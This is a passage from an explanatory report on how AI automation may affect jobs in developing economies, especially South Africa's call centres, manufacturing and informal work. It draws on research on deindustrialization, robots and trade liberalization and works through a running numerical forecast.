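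Call-centre agents who leave the industry do not usually move into better jobs. Revelio Labs tracked former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs. Only 10.8% went into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Call centres, data labelling and freelancing in Africa

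South Africa has made call centres part of its plan for reducing youth unemployment. The government pays incentives to outsourcing companies that create jobs serving foreign customers, and most of those jobs must go to young people. These jobs are attractive because they require good spoken English and usually a school-leaving certificate, but not a degree.

The Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator, a South African organisation that helps young people into work, expects AI to improve these jobs. *AI drives rise of hybrid entry-level roles in SA* (Malinga, 2026) summarises its research with the consultancy Bridgespan. The two organisations judge that more than 40% of the industry's tasks could technically be automated, but they expect employers to redesign entry-level roles so that agents check the AI's answers, take over when it fails, and deal with upset customers. They expect South Africa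 to compete on its English and its agents' empathy, while cheaper countries rely on automation.

That may describe the remaining jobs correctly, but it doesn't establish how many there will be. Suppose AI resolves 60 of every 100 queries, and the other 40 are harder and take 1.5 times as long as the old average. The agents' workload then falls by 40%, from 100 to 40 × 1.5 = 60. The remaining queries would have to take 2.5 times as long as the old average for the call centre to need as many agents as before. Other countries also want the difficult work. Punongbayan recommends complex customer support to the Philippines for much the same reasons, and the two countries cannot both increase their share of the same contracts.

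Data labelling differs from call-centre work because AI increases the demand for it. Workers in Kenya and elsewhere tag images, transcribe speech and rate chatbots' answers, and AI companies use the results to train their models. But models can now label much of the simple material, and the remaining work increasingly requires specialists such as programmers and doctors. Companies can also move the jobs easily. In 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya. Forecasters should therefore not assume that growing investment in AI will mean more work for Kenyan labellers.

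Online freelancers are even more exposed to decisions abroad, since they often have no local employer to find them other work. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, point out that a robot affects work in one place, while generative AI can do digital tasks anywhere. A client in Chicago can use it to replace a copywriter in Lagos without building or moving anything. The World Bank thinks freelancing may face the same substitution as other business services, but the job advertisements it analyzed do not cover freelance work.

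A Nigerian translator who loses three of her four clients still counts as employed. Earnings are therefore a better outcome to forecast than employment for freelancers and data labellers, as they are for motorcycle-taxi drivers.

### Foreign customers in the running example

South Africa's labour force survey does not record where an employer's customers live, so the number of export-service jobs has to be assumed. The running example assumes 100,000, or 2.4 per 1,000 adults: 2.0 automation-prone jobs, such as call-centre agents and claims clerks, and 0.4 jobs for managers, trainers and software staff.

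The 2.0 automation-prone jobs are already among the 24 in the local calculation, so they have to come out before the export line goes in:

- Automation-prone jobs serving local customers: 24 − 2 = 22
- Local jobs displaced: 22 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 3.3

The other 0.4 need no adjustment, because the local calculation assumed no net change in jobs that are not automation-prone.

For the export jobs, the adoption estimate starts at 42%, the share of larger American firms that already use agents or process automation, instead of the 14% used for local employers. If the odds again double every two years, adoption reaches 80% by 2031. The example assumes that AI saves 50% of the labour where customers use it, a little more than the 40% in local offices, because chatbots can resolve many queries without an agent. According to Revelio Labs, the chief executive of the outsourcing company TaskUs said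 that AI agents could cut customer-support costs by 25% to 50%, so the assumption is at the top of that range. Labour per query then falls by 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

In the central case, demand for the service grows by 20% because the service has become cheaper, and South Africa's share stays the same. There is no separate offset because the growth in demand already serves as one. The number of jobs in 2031 is 2.4 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.7.

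| Case | Demand | South Africa's share | Labour per query | Jobs per 1,000 adults in 2031 | Change from 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | +10% | −20% | −65% | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Central | +20% | No change | −40% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Favourable | +30% | +30% | −20% | 3.2 | +0.8 |

The favourable case is plausible because South Africa is a small exporter. If it won work equal to 1% of the jobs in Philippine contact centres and business processing, its own industry would gain about 17,000 jobs and grow by a sixth. The Philippines has no comparable rival to take work from, except perhaps India.

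In the central case, AI displaces 3.3 local jobs and 0.7 export jobs per 1,000 adults, or 4.0 in total. That is about 170,000 jobs nationally, compared with 150,000 without the export jobs. Nearly all of the 170,000 are formal jobs.

Young people looking for a first job are affected more than the loss of 0.7 jobs per 1,000 adults would imply. If 30% of agents leave each year, an industry that stays at 2.4 jobs per 1,000 adults will recruit 3.6 people per 1,000 over five years. If it shrinks steadily to 1.7 jobs, it will recruit only about 2.4, which means about 50,000 fewer openings nationally. A forecaster should report the missing openings separately from the lost jobs and not add the two together, because many of the missing openings are jobs that were cut when an agent left.

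All of these figures assume that, without AI, the industry would have grown at the same rate as the population. If the government's incentives would instead have doubled its size by 2031, the baseline is 4.8 jobs per 1,000 adults and the central estimate of the loss rises to 1.3 per 1,000. Most of that loss would be jobs that were never created, so it would not appear in statistics on people losing jobs.

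## Adding factory jobs that may never be created

Forecasts based on existing jobs also leave out the factory work that a country expected to gain as it grew richer. Suppose an American clothing company plans a factory with 5,000 jobs in Ethiopia, but buys robots for a plant in South Carolina instead. No Ethiopian loses a job, and the number of Ethiopian jobs exposed to AI stays the same. But 5,000 people who might have left small farms or street stalls for a regular wage keep working there.

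Few industries other than manufacturing could hire so many unemployed people. The economist Dani Rodrik explains in *Premature deindustrialization* (2016) that manufacturing has traditionally employed large numbers of unskilled workers, unlike mining or finance. Factories can also sell abroad, so they can grow even when people at home have little money to spend.

### An earlier and lower peak

As a country develops, manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises while people leave farming. It then falls as factories need fewer workers and customers spend more on services. The working-paper version of Rodrik's study, *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015), tests whether this pattern has changed, using data on 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012. In simplified form, it estimates:

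Share of jobs = a × ln(income) + b × ln(income)² + population terms + country effect + period effect + error

Income is GDP per person, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because a is positive and b is negative, the share rises with income and then falls, peaking where ln(income) = −a ÷ (2b). The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography. The period effect shows how much the share differed from its 1950s level for a country with the same income and population.

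The period effects became more negative in every decade. After 2000, manufacturing's share of jobs was 11.7 percentage points lower than in the 1950s at the same income and population. A second regression let the effect of income differ before and after 1990, which moved the peak in manufacturing's share.

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing's peak share of jobs | 21.5% | 18.9% |
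| Income per person at that peak (1990 international dollars) | $12,088 | $4,447 |

Manufacturing's peak share of employment fell only modestly, but countries now reach it at about a third of the earlier income. Britain, Sweden and Italy had incomes of around $14,000 when their shares peaked, while India and many African countries had about $700. Rodrik picked these national peaks by eye, so their dates are approximate. South Africa's share peaked in 1981, long before AI could have affected it.

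The decline was largest in Latin America, while Asian countries mostly escaped it. In a separate set of 40 mainly European countries, nearly all the factory employment lost between 1995 and 2009 was among low-skilled workers, the group that poorer countries most need to employ.

### Trade, technology and world prices

Rodrik attributes much of the decline in rich countries to technology. Productivity grows faster in factories than elsewhere, so manufactured goods become relatively cheap. If customers do not buy enough extra goods, factories need fewer workers.

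This explanation does not work for a small developing country, because it sells at world prices and can export what its own people do not buy. In Rodrik's model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country moves in the same direction as this sum:

Change in the relative world price of manufactured goods + productivity growth in factories − productivity growth elsewhere

Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in Ghana's factories and by 1% in the rest of its economy. If world prices are steady, the sum of the productivity growth gap and the price change is +2, and factories gain workers. If the relative price of manufactured goods falls by 4% a year, the sum is −2 and factories lose workers, even though their productivity is growing faster than in the rest of the economy.

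Rodrik therefore gives trade the larger role in the deindustrialization of developing countries. Many of them had built up industries behind tariffs and lost customers to imports when they opened their markets. They also "imported" deindustrialization as world prices for manufactured goods fell. *Premature Deindustrialisation in the Developing World* (Rodrik, 2017) adds that countries with smaller manufacturing sectors moved further out of manufacturing, which is consistent with an effect of world prices.

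The distinction between trade and technology isn't clear-cut, because better technology abroad is one reason world prices fall. By lowering those prices, AI could harm African factories even if no African employer uses it. The model also assumes that everyone has a job, so it can show whether people work in factories or elsewhere, but not whether they work at all, which matters more in South Africa.

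### Factory work returns, mostly in small workshops

Manufacturing's share of jobs has since risen in parts of Africa and Asia. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021), in *A manufacturing renaissance?*, built a database of 51 countries from 1990 to 2018 that includes informal workers. Between 2010 and 2018, the average share rose from 7.2% to 8.4% in sub-Saharan Africa and from 11.9% to 13.4% in developing Asia. In Latin America it continued to fall, from 11.0% to 10.3%.

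Kruse and colleagues then ran a regression much like Rodrik's. For a given income and population, the share in sub-Saharan Africa was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s, excluding Mauritius, whose textile industry had boomed and shrunk. Rodrik had found a fall of 3.5 points between the 1960s and the years after 2000. To find out why the results differed, they changed their data step by step to resemble his.

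| Data for sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | Change in manufacturing's share of jobs, 1990s to 2010s |
|---|---|
| New database | +1.9 points |
| New database, with years before 1990 added | +1.5 points |
| Rodrik's countries only | +0.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Rodrik's countries, older employment levels | −0.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Rodrik's countries, older employment levels, older income and population figures | −1.8 points |

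The choice of countries, the employment figures, and the income and population figures each account for about a third of the 3.7-point gap, and the longer period explains little of it. The new database includes Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Lesotho and Mozambique, where manufacturing employment had grown quickly. Some countries also made large revisions to their national accounts. Nigeria's 2013 revision nearly doubled the measured size of its economy, which changes the share of factory jobs that the regression predicts for it.

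Newer data are probably better, but sources can still disagree widely. In Ethiopia, labour force surveys imply that manufacturing employment grew by 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013, while surveys of small-scale industry imply growth of 14.6% a year between 2006 and 2014. Over eight years, the first rate adds about a quarter to employment and the second nearly triples it. Kruse and colleagues combined several sources to get their figure, but another team could reasonably have chosen a different one.

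The kind of manufacturing matters as much as the amount. In 12 African countries, the share of all jobs in small, unregistered manufacturing firms rose by 1.1 percentage points between the 1990s and the 2010s, after the same adjustments, while the share in registered factories fell by 0.4 points. Yet registered factories came to produce a larger share of GDP, and unregistered firms a smaller one. A tailor with one sewing machine in a market in Ouagadougou counts as a manufacturing worker, and many of the new jobs may be more like hers than like assembly-line work. The split is rough. The researchers calculated unregistered employment by subtracting the workers in industrial surveys from total manufacturing employment, so errors in either number affect it.

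These workshops seem to sell mainly to local customers. In the 2010s, manufacturing's share of jobs fell in countries that specialised in exporting manufactured goods but not in the others. So Africa probably has more manufacturing workers than Rodrik's data suggested, but most of the new workers are not in the productive export factories that made other countries rich. Viet Nam is closer to that older pattern, because registered firms created many of its new jobs.

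### American robots and jobs in Mexico and Colombia

Industrial robots provide some evidence of how automation in one country affects factory work in another. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) compared 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. An area was highly exposed to American robots if its export plants belonged to industries in which American firms had relied heavily on Mexican imports and later installed many robots. Because conditions in Mexico, such as a shortage of workers, might have led American firms to buy robots, Faber predicted robot use in the United States from robot use in nine European countries.

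Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed areas. With average exposure, the share of working-age people in private employment was 0.43 percentage points lower than it would have been with no exposure, or about 270,000 fewer jobs across Mexico. The effect was strongest for machine operators with little schooling, and exports fell by a similar amount. Faber notes that the missing production may have returned to the United States or may never have moved to Mexico. In the second case, no existing workers lost their jobs, as with the Ethiopian factory.

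In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) agree with Faber about Mexico's exports but not about employment. They estimate that one more robot per 1,000 American workers, about twice the increase between 2004 and 2014, reduced growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. They found no effect on overall wage employment, because gains elsewhere offset the manufacturing jobs lost in areas that specialised in easily automated tasks. Their export data start only in 2004, while Faber's comparison begins before most of the robots arrived. This makes Faber's estimate more convincing for the long run, but also more likely to pick up other changes in Mexican industry over 25 years.

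Colombia had only 124 robots of its own in 2016, so researchers there can ignore the effects of local automation. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) uses social security records to estimate that 70,000 new American robots eliminated between 63,000 and 100,000 formal jobs in Colombia from 2011 to 2016. The effect was smaller where more people worked informally, perhaps because informal work absorbed part of the shock.

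The estimate seems too high. It implies at least 12,000 lost jobs a year, while Faber's figure implies about 11,000 a year for Mexico, which sells far more to the United States. A later study by three of the same researchers, *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), also points to a smaller effect. It followed 2.9 million Colombians who had formal jobs in 2009. Over seven years, those in highly exposed industries earned 1.4% less than those in barely exposed ones, but did not work significantly fewer years. Workers who changed employers within the same industry avoided the loss, while those who moved to another industry or area lost the most.

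These results are reassuring only about existing workers. The 2.9 million don't include someone who left school in 2012 and never found a factory job. The earlier study did include new recruits and found that employers in exposed industries hired fewer people, so some of the harm may have fallen on newcomers. But it also found more dismissals, while the later study found fewer workers leaving their jobs, and the later study's omission of newcomers cannot explain that difference. The fall in exports to the United States was mainly in primary products, such as crops and minerals, so Colombia is a weak test of how robots affect factories.

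### Why robots can also increase imports from poorer countries

Robots do not always reduce trade with poorer countries. In *Robots, tasks, and trade*, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2023) compared industries in many countries and found that those using more robots imported more from less developed countries and increased their exports to them even more.

Robots have two opposing effects on how much a manufacturer buys from its suppliers. They lower its costs, so it sells more and needs more parts and materials, but they may also let it make some of those parts itself. Suppose an American appliance company buys $100 million of parts a year from Mexico, and robots help it sell 15% more appliances. If it keeps its suppliers, its Mexican purchases rise to $115 million. If it also starts making a fifth of the parts at home, they fall to $92 million. Sales would then have to rise by 25%, rather than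 15%, to keep its Mexican purchases at $100 million.

The result depends on what the poorer country sells. Mexico's export plants specialised in assembling parts into finished goods, work that industrial robots can often do. A country that supplies copper or cotton is more likely to benefit from higher production. Faber points out that the general finding that imports rise disappears when the analysis covers only the United States, which fits the results for Mexico.

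The even larger increase in exports from countries with robots gives people in poorer countries cheaper goods, and Artuc and colleagues think robots in rich countries may raise wages and living standards in poorer ones. But the same goods compete with local factories, much as in Rodrik's explanation. A South African family may pay less for a washing machine while fewer South Africans make them.

### What better robots would mean for clothing and electronics

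Faber's data end in 2015 and the Colombian data in 2016, when most industrial robots repeated fixed movements. Sewing is hard for such machines because cloth folds and stretches. In electronics, machines have long placed components on circuit boards, but people still do much of the final assembly. AI could help robots use camera images to adjust their movements and make them cheaper to set up for each new product. The World Bank lists the spread of AI to manual tasks among the factors that will determine the size of AI's effects.

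Factories will only use a capable robot if it is cheap enough. Suppose a sewing robot costs $100,000, works for 20,000 hours over its life and replaces two people. Faber cites an estimate that installation and integration add 40% to 150% to a robot's price. The robot would then cost $3.50 to $6.25 for each hour of human work it replaces, before electricity and repairs.

An American factory that pays $20 an hour would buy the robot, and an Ethiopian factory that pays 50 cents would not. But a clothing company choosing between the two countries compares the cost of the robot in America with the cost of a worker in Ethiopia, after allowing for shipping, tariffs and delivery time. At these prices the Ethiopian worker is still much cheaper. Even if AI reduced the cost of installation to nothing, the robot would cost $2.50 an hour.

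Middle-income countries are in a more difficult position. Robots can already compete on cost with a worker who earns $5 an hour, which may be one reason they affected Mexico. South African factories have similar labour costs and are farther from their main export markets. The prices here are invented, but the comparison suggests that the poorest countries will keep their cost advantage in sewing longer than South Africa will keep its own in assembling cars.

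Early attempts to bring this work home were not very successful. Adidas built two highly automated shoe factories, one in Germany and one in the United States. Together they could make 500,000 pairs a year with about 160 workers, while a typical factory in Asia employed more than 1,000. By 2020 Adidas had closed both and planned to use the technology at suppliers in Asia. That kept production in Asia, but a supplier that automates may still hire fewer people. A forecaster should track employment in Asian and African factories as well as announcements that production is moving home.

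### Whether services could employ as many people

Services are the obvious alternative if factories don't provide enough jobs, but Rodrik doubted in 2015 that they could employ as many people. Software and finance are productive and can sell abroad, but they mostly hire well-educated people. Hairdressing, retail and similar services employ people with little schooling, but they depend on local customers' incomes.

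Suppose 100 hairdressers in a town learn to work 20% faster. If their customers want the same number of haircuts, the town needs only about 83 hairdressers. An export factory that becomes 20% more productive can lower its prices and find new customers abroad, so it may hire more people.

In 2024 Rodrik and the economist Joseph Stiglitz proposed a strategy that relies partly on these ordinary services. They argued that export manufacturing could no longer do for poor countries what it had done for East Asia, and that governments should help raise productivity in the services that employ most people. This would probably raise some workers' earnings, but it is less clear that it would create many more jobs, since local demand would still limit how much the services could sell.

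AI could weaken one of Rodrik's objections if it takes over the more expert parts of a job, because employers may then be willing to hire people with less training. For example, a community health worker might handle cases that used to require a nurse. This would help most in services such as publicly funded health care, where people need far more than they now get and someone can pay for it. The government's budget, rather than a shortage of nurses, would then limit how much care people receive.

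Exported services employ too few people to make up for the missing factory jobs soon. The running example assumes 2.4 export-service jobs per 1,000 South African adults, and even the favourable case for 2031 adds only 0.8. Manufacturing's share of jobs in South Africa is now about 10%, compared with the peak of 18.9% that Rodrik estimated for a typical country after 1990. Closing that gap would take about 37 more jobs per 1,000 adults, or about 15 times the number in export services now.

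### Clerical jobs that may disappear before they arrive

A country that grows richer could also expect to gain clerical jobs, another route to secure work, but AI may take over clerical work before those jobs are created.

As a rough estimate based on current employment averages, a low-income country with 10 million workers would go from about 300,000 automation-prone jobs, mostly clerical, to 800,000 by the time it reached upper-middle income. If AI reduced the staff needed for the same work by 40%, the country would have 480,000 instead. It would still gain 180,000 of these jobs, but that is 320,000 fewer than it might have expected.

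In this example, a country still adds clerical jobs as it grows richer, but far fewer than it would without AI. That may be too optimistic, because a country needs decades to become that much richer and AI will keep improving in the meantime. A new bank may also never hire the clerks that an older bank would have to dismiss. But cheaper office work could help more small firms keep proper accounts, apply for loans and grow, and some of those firms would need staff.

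So far, employment data do not show that the route has closed. The World Bank finds that employment in developing countries has increased in the sectors most exposed to AI, and that ChatGPT has displaced many more jobs in high-income countries than in poorer ones. Sectors are a crude measure, though, because a bank's total employment can rise as it adds salespeople and programmers, even if it hires no more clerks. To test the claim properly, a forecaster would need to track how many school-leavers enter clerical jobs each year.

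### Missing factory jobs in the running example

The running example assumes that South Africa has 1.6 million manufacturing jobs, close to the figure in recent labour force surveys. That is about 38 jobs per 1,000 adults. The main baseline keeps this ratio constant until 2031. Because the working-age population is growing, factories would have to add about 87,000 jobs in five years to maintain that ratio.

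No study has measured how many of those jobs AI-guided robots will prevent, so the example uses estimates from research on earlier robots. Faber's estimate for Mexico is equivalent to a loss of 4.3 jobs per 1,000 working-age people over 25 years, or about 0.9 over five. The higher Colombian estimate is equivalent to a loss of between 2 and 3 per 1,000 over a similar period. At the low end, the study of trade by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers suggests that growing demand could cancel out the loss.

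| Case | Basis | Missing factory jobs per 1,000 adults in 2031 | Net change in factory jobs since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Higher demand offsets relocation and competition | 0 | +87,000 |
| Central | Mexican estimate, scaled to five years | 1 | +42,000 |
| High | Top of the Colombian estimate | 3 | −47,000 |

In the central case, South African manufacturing gains 42,000 jobs instead of 87,000. Only in the high case does it shrink.

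The central estimate could be wrong in either direction. The effect may be smaller because South Africa depends less on a single rich neighbour than Mexico does. It may be larger because robots are likely to become cheaper and more capable than those installed before 2015. The estimate also leaves out robots that South African factories install themselves. In Rodrik's model, these robots would help local factories compete and hire, although an individual factory might well cut staff.

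A government that expected to industrialize would compare the result with a more ambitious baseline. If manufacturing's share of South African jobs rose as fast as the African average did between 2010 and 2018, it would gain about 0.75 percentage points in five years. That would add 3 factory jobs per 1,000 adults, raising the baseline to 41. In the central case, the country would then have 40. If something other than AI, such as unreliable electricity, prevented the expansion, the country would have 37 factory jobs per 1,000 adults. That is four fewer than the ambitious baseline, and AI would account for only one of the four.

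The same caution applies to the gap of 37 jobs between South Africa and Rodrik's peak. The gap is far larger than any estimate of AI's effect here, but it belongs in the baseline because the country's share of factory jobs has been below its own peak since 1981.

The missing factory jobs do not overlap with the 4.0 local and export jobs that AI displaces in the central case, since those are mainly office jobs. A forecaster should still report the missing factory jobs on a separate line, as 1 per 1,000 adults with a range of 0 to 3, because the evidence for them is much weaker.

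## Turning lost and missing jobs into unemployment and informal work

In the central case, South Africa has 5 fewer formal jobs per 1,000 adults in 2031 than it would have had without further AI, or about 210,000 fewer nationally. Of these 5 jobs, 4 are displaced by AI, nearly all in offices, and 1 is a factory job that employers would otherwise have created. The number of unemployed people will rise by less than 210,000 if some of those affected start selling food or stop looking for work.

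### Where the missing jobs show up

Everyone who loses a job, or never gets one that would otherwise have existed, must appear somewhere in the labour force survey:

Lost and missing jobs = other formal work + informal work + job search + outside the labour force

Some people in the last group still want work, so they count in the expanded unemployment rate.

Suppose 100 clerks lose their jobs. A year later, 40 have other formal jobs, 20 work informally, 25 are searching and 15 have left the labour force. A researcher who followed these clerks would conclude that 60 had found work. But if the 40 formal jobs would have existed anyway, the clerks have taken them from 40 other applicants, who must then find other work, keep searching or leave the labour force. For the country as a whole, the "other formal work" term should count only additional formal jobs.

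The running example already counts those additional jobs through the 25% offset for local work and the growth in demand for exports. Lower wages could in theory create more, but according to an estimate cited by Banerjee and colleagues, South African wages seem to stop responding to unemployment when it is as high as it is today. The example therefore assumes no other formal work, so all absorption has to come from informal work.

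### A model in which informal work absorbs everyone

*Cheaper AI, More Informality* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy in which about half of all work is informal, as in much of Latin America. Formal firms make tradable goods using machinery, labour and imported AI. Informal firms sell local services and use only labour.

A formal firm decides how much AI to use per worker by comparing the price of AI with the wage:

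AI ÷ formal workers = constant × (wage ÷ price of AI)^σ

The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 1.5% more AI per worker when σ is 1.5, and about 0.8% more when σ is 0.8. When σ is above 1, cheaper AI raises spending on AI relative to spending on wages, and economists call AI and workers substitutes. When σ is below 1, they are complements, because firms get little out of extra AI without people to work with it.

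Informal output depends on the number of informal workers:

Informal output = constant × (informal workers)^0.65

Doubling the number of workers raises output by only 57%, because each newcomer adds less than the one before. For example, a second barber at the same taxi rank does not double the number of haircuts.

Workers in the model move freely between the two sectors until an extra hour pays the same in both. When formal firms need fewer workers, some move into informal work, where hourly pay falls until it matches the formal wage again. If people have more money to spend on informal services, those services become more expensive and informal pay rises.

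Montes-Rojas and colleagues then simulated a 1% fall in the world price of AI. The table gives the total deviation from the starting point over 20 quarters, in thousandths. The ranges come from varying how quickly returns diminish in informal work.

| Outcome | σ = 1.5 (substitutes) | σ = 0.8 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
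| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Cheaper AI slightly reduces formal employment in the first case and increases it in the second. Informal employment and wages rise in both, because formal firms produce more and people spend part of the extra income on informal services.

These effects are tiny. If the deviations are proportions of the starting level, formal employment in the first case is on average 0.0005% lower over the five years. In a country with South Africa's 11.3 million formal jobs, that would be fewer than 60 jobs. The simulated fall in AI prices is only 1%, and about half of it has disappeared after seven quarters. Actual AI prices fall by far more and do not rebound, so the model is more useful for the direction of the effects than for their size.

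Informal employment grows by at least five times as much as formal employment shrinks, although the two sectors start out the same size. Most of the extra informal work must therefore come from people choosing to work more hours at higher pay, and only a small part from people AI has displaced.

The results also depend on how easily customers switch between formal and informal goods. In the main version, formal employment falls only when σ is above about 1.35. The threshold is higher than 1 because cheaper AI also leads firms to expand and invest. If customers switch easily, the threshold rises to about 1.88. If they need the two kinds of goods together, as a car owner needs a roadside mechanic, formal employment falls at once even when σ is 0.8. Nobody has directly estimated σ for AI in Latin America, but Montes-Rojas and colleagues infer a range of 0.8 to 1.6 from studies of exposure, which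 includes values on both sides of the main version's threshold.

A second simulation gives more reason to doubt that informal work can absorb people without formal jobs. In it, firms shift towards AI although its price has not fallen, perhaps because managers are following a fashion. Formal employment and wages fall. Informal employment falls too, because it depends on customers' spending, and households have less to spend on services such as haircuts.

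The model's main limit is that it has no open unemployment. Workers move freely and wages equalize, so anyone who wants to work at the going wage can, and anyone without work has chosen not to work. This is a tolerable simplification for Bolivia, but not for South Africa, where 200 of every 1,000 adults are looking for work and barriers keep many of them out of informal trade.

### Queuing for formal jobs

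An older model starts from unemployment. In 1970, Harris and Todaro, in *Migration, Unemployment and Development*, asked why people in tropical Africa kept leaving farms for cities that already had many unemployed. *Life Earnings and Rural‐Urban Migration* describes their answer as a lottery in which the winners get a well-paid city job and the losers are unemployed. People keep buying tickets as long as the average prize is better than staying at home. The queue stops growing when:

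(formal jobs ÷ people working or waiting in the city) × formal wage = rural income

Suppose a formal job in the city pays 300 a month and farming yields 200. People will keep moving to the city until two thirds of its workforce have formal jobs. With 100 formal jobs, the city therefore has a workforce of 150, of whom 50 are unemployed. If a new factory adds 10 jobs, the workforce grows to 165 and the number of unemployed people rises by 5, to 55.

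The number of job seekers can also grow without migration, because news of hiring may persuade discouraged people to start looking again. Suppose the running example gains 10 formal jobs per 1,000 adults, and 20 discouraged people begin to search. After 10 job seekers fill the jobs, the number still looking has risen from 200 to 210.

- Official rate before: 200 ÷ (396 + 200) = 33.6%
- Official rate after: 210 ÷ (406 + 210) = 34.1%

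The expanded rate, which already included the 20 discouraged people, falls from 43.8% to 42.3%. At South Africa's level of unemployment, extra jobs raise the official rate if each one leads more than about 1.5 people to start looking for work. When AI removes office jobs, some people will stop looking for them, which limits the rise in the official rate or even lowers it.

Harris and Todaro's queuing model is closer to South African conditions than a model with a single wage for everyone, but it assumes that waiting for a job is worthwhile. That assumption fits poorly with Kingdon and Knight's evidence of long unemployment in poor households, which suggests that many people were queuing because they had no better option. Neither model provides an absorption rate for South Africa, so a forecaster has to estimate one from what people did after earlier shocks.

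### What Brazilians did after the tariff cuts

Between 1990 and 1995, Brazil cut its average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8%. Clothing and rubber producers lost a great deal of protection, while farms lost almost none, so the harm to each region depended on what it produced. The size of each cut probably didn't reflect how an industry was doing in 1990, because the government had set the pattern of protection in 1957.

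Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, calculated the average tariff cut for each region, giving more weight to industries that employed more of its workers. They then used census data to compare changes in 405 local labour markets:

Change in share of adults = θ × regional tariff cut + state effect + earlier trend + error

The share can be, for example, the share of adults who work informally, and θ measures how much more it changed in regions where tariffs fell further. The tariff cut was about 10 percentage points larger in a region at the 90th percentile than in one at the 10th, so the results below compare a heavily affected region with one that the reform barely affected.

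By 2000, the share of adults without work had risen by 3.0 percentage points more in the hard-hit region, and the share in informal work by 2.1 points more. Everyone else had a formal job, so the formal share must have fallen by about 5.1 points more. Informal work had absorbed about 41% of that loss (2.1 ÷ 5.1). By 2010, the difference in the share without work had disappeared, and the difference in informal work had grown to 5.3 points. Informal work had absorbed practically all of the loss, but this had taken some 15 years after the last tariff cuts.

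In 2000, the increase in informal work came from employees without a signed work card, the document that gives Brazilian workers their legal rights. By 2010, it came almost entirely from self-employed people. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak infer that many displaced workers spent years without work and then settled for self-employment.

Informal earnings had fallen by 4.3% more in the hard-hit region by 2000, as expected when more people compete for the same customers. By 2010 there was no significant difference, even though informal work had grown further. Earnings recovered only among less educated workers. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that poorer customers had switched to cheaper informal goods, but they had no data on local spending to test this.

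The damage looks more lasting in records that follow individual formal workers. Over 21 years, people who had worked in farming, mining or manufacturing in a hard-hit region spent 9.9 fewer months in formal jobs than similar people elsewhere, out of an average of 125. The gap kept widening long after tariffs stopped falling, probably because investors gradually put their money into other regions. The workers did not move away in noticeable numbers. Tariffs had never protected shops and other services, but their workers still lost 5.7 months of formal work, partly because they could no longer move into factory jobs.

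These are all comparisons between regions, so the method would not detect it if the reform made every Brazilian region richer or poorer by the same amount. The shock was also about ten times as large as the one in the running example, at 51 formal jobs per 1,000 adults instead of 5.

### When inspectors are close by

Whether a firm can keep people on without a contract depends on the risk of getting caught. Ponczek and Ulyssea (2021), in *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade*, studied the same tariff cuts and measured how far each region was from a labour office. Brazilian inspectors travel by car, so they visit distant firms less often. Ponczek and Ulyssea telephoned all 121 offices to ask when they had opened, and used only those from before 1990 to avoid counting offices that the government had opened in response to the crisis.

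| Effect of a large tariff cut by 2000, percentage points | Informal work | Not working |
|---|---|---|
| All adults (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak) | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| No high-school diploma, strict enforcement (Ponczek and Ulyssea) | +3 | +3.9 |
| No high-school diploma, weak enforcement (Ponczek and Ulyssea) | +10 | About 0 |
| High-school graduates, all regions (Ponczek and Ulyssea) | No clear effect | +1.2 |

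The first row gives informal work as a share of all adults and includes the self-employed. The other rows give it as a share of private-sector employees, so dividing one column by the other would not give an absorption rate for them. The second and third rows still differ sharply. Less educated workers moved into informal jobs where inspectors were far away, and hardly any more of them were out of work, but many more ended up with no job where inspectors were near.

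Part of the 10-point increase came from employers who moved existing staff off the books. Formal employment fell further in regions with weak enforcement, though more registered firms survived there. Some of the workers moved off the books would have kept their contracts in a region with stricter inspectors, so it would be misleading to say that informal work rescued them.

Distance could also reflect remoteness or poor public services, so Ponczek and Ulyssea controlled for the distance to the state capital, local government spending and earlier levels of informality, among other things. The result for informal work remained, but the result for people without work became slightly weaker and only marginally significant.

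### South Africa and Botswana after the same reform

South Africa also opened its markets in the 1990s, but with far more unemployment and far less informal work than Brazil. Erten, Leight and Tregenna (2019), in *Trade liberalization and local labor market adjustment in South Africa*, examined the tariff cuts from 1994 to 2004. As in the Brazilian studies, they measured each district's exposure as a weighted average of the tariff cuts. They compared what happened to individual workers in more and less exposed districts.

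According to the World Bank's summary in *The Distributional Impacts of Trade*, employment grew more slowly in the more exposed districts, mainly because of manufacturing. The effect came through jobs rather than incomes. This is roughly what we would expect if informal work absorbed few displaced workers. If many former factory workers had set up stalls, more people would have kept some kind of work and average earnings would probably have dropped.

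Earnings may have taken longer to respond. *Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021) finds that jobs and incomes grew more slowly from 1996 to 2011 in the South African municipalities more exposed to trade liberalization, with a larger effect on earnings in the long run. In Brazil, by contrast, informal earnings recovered.

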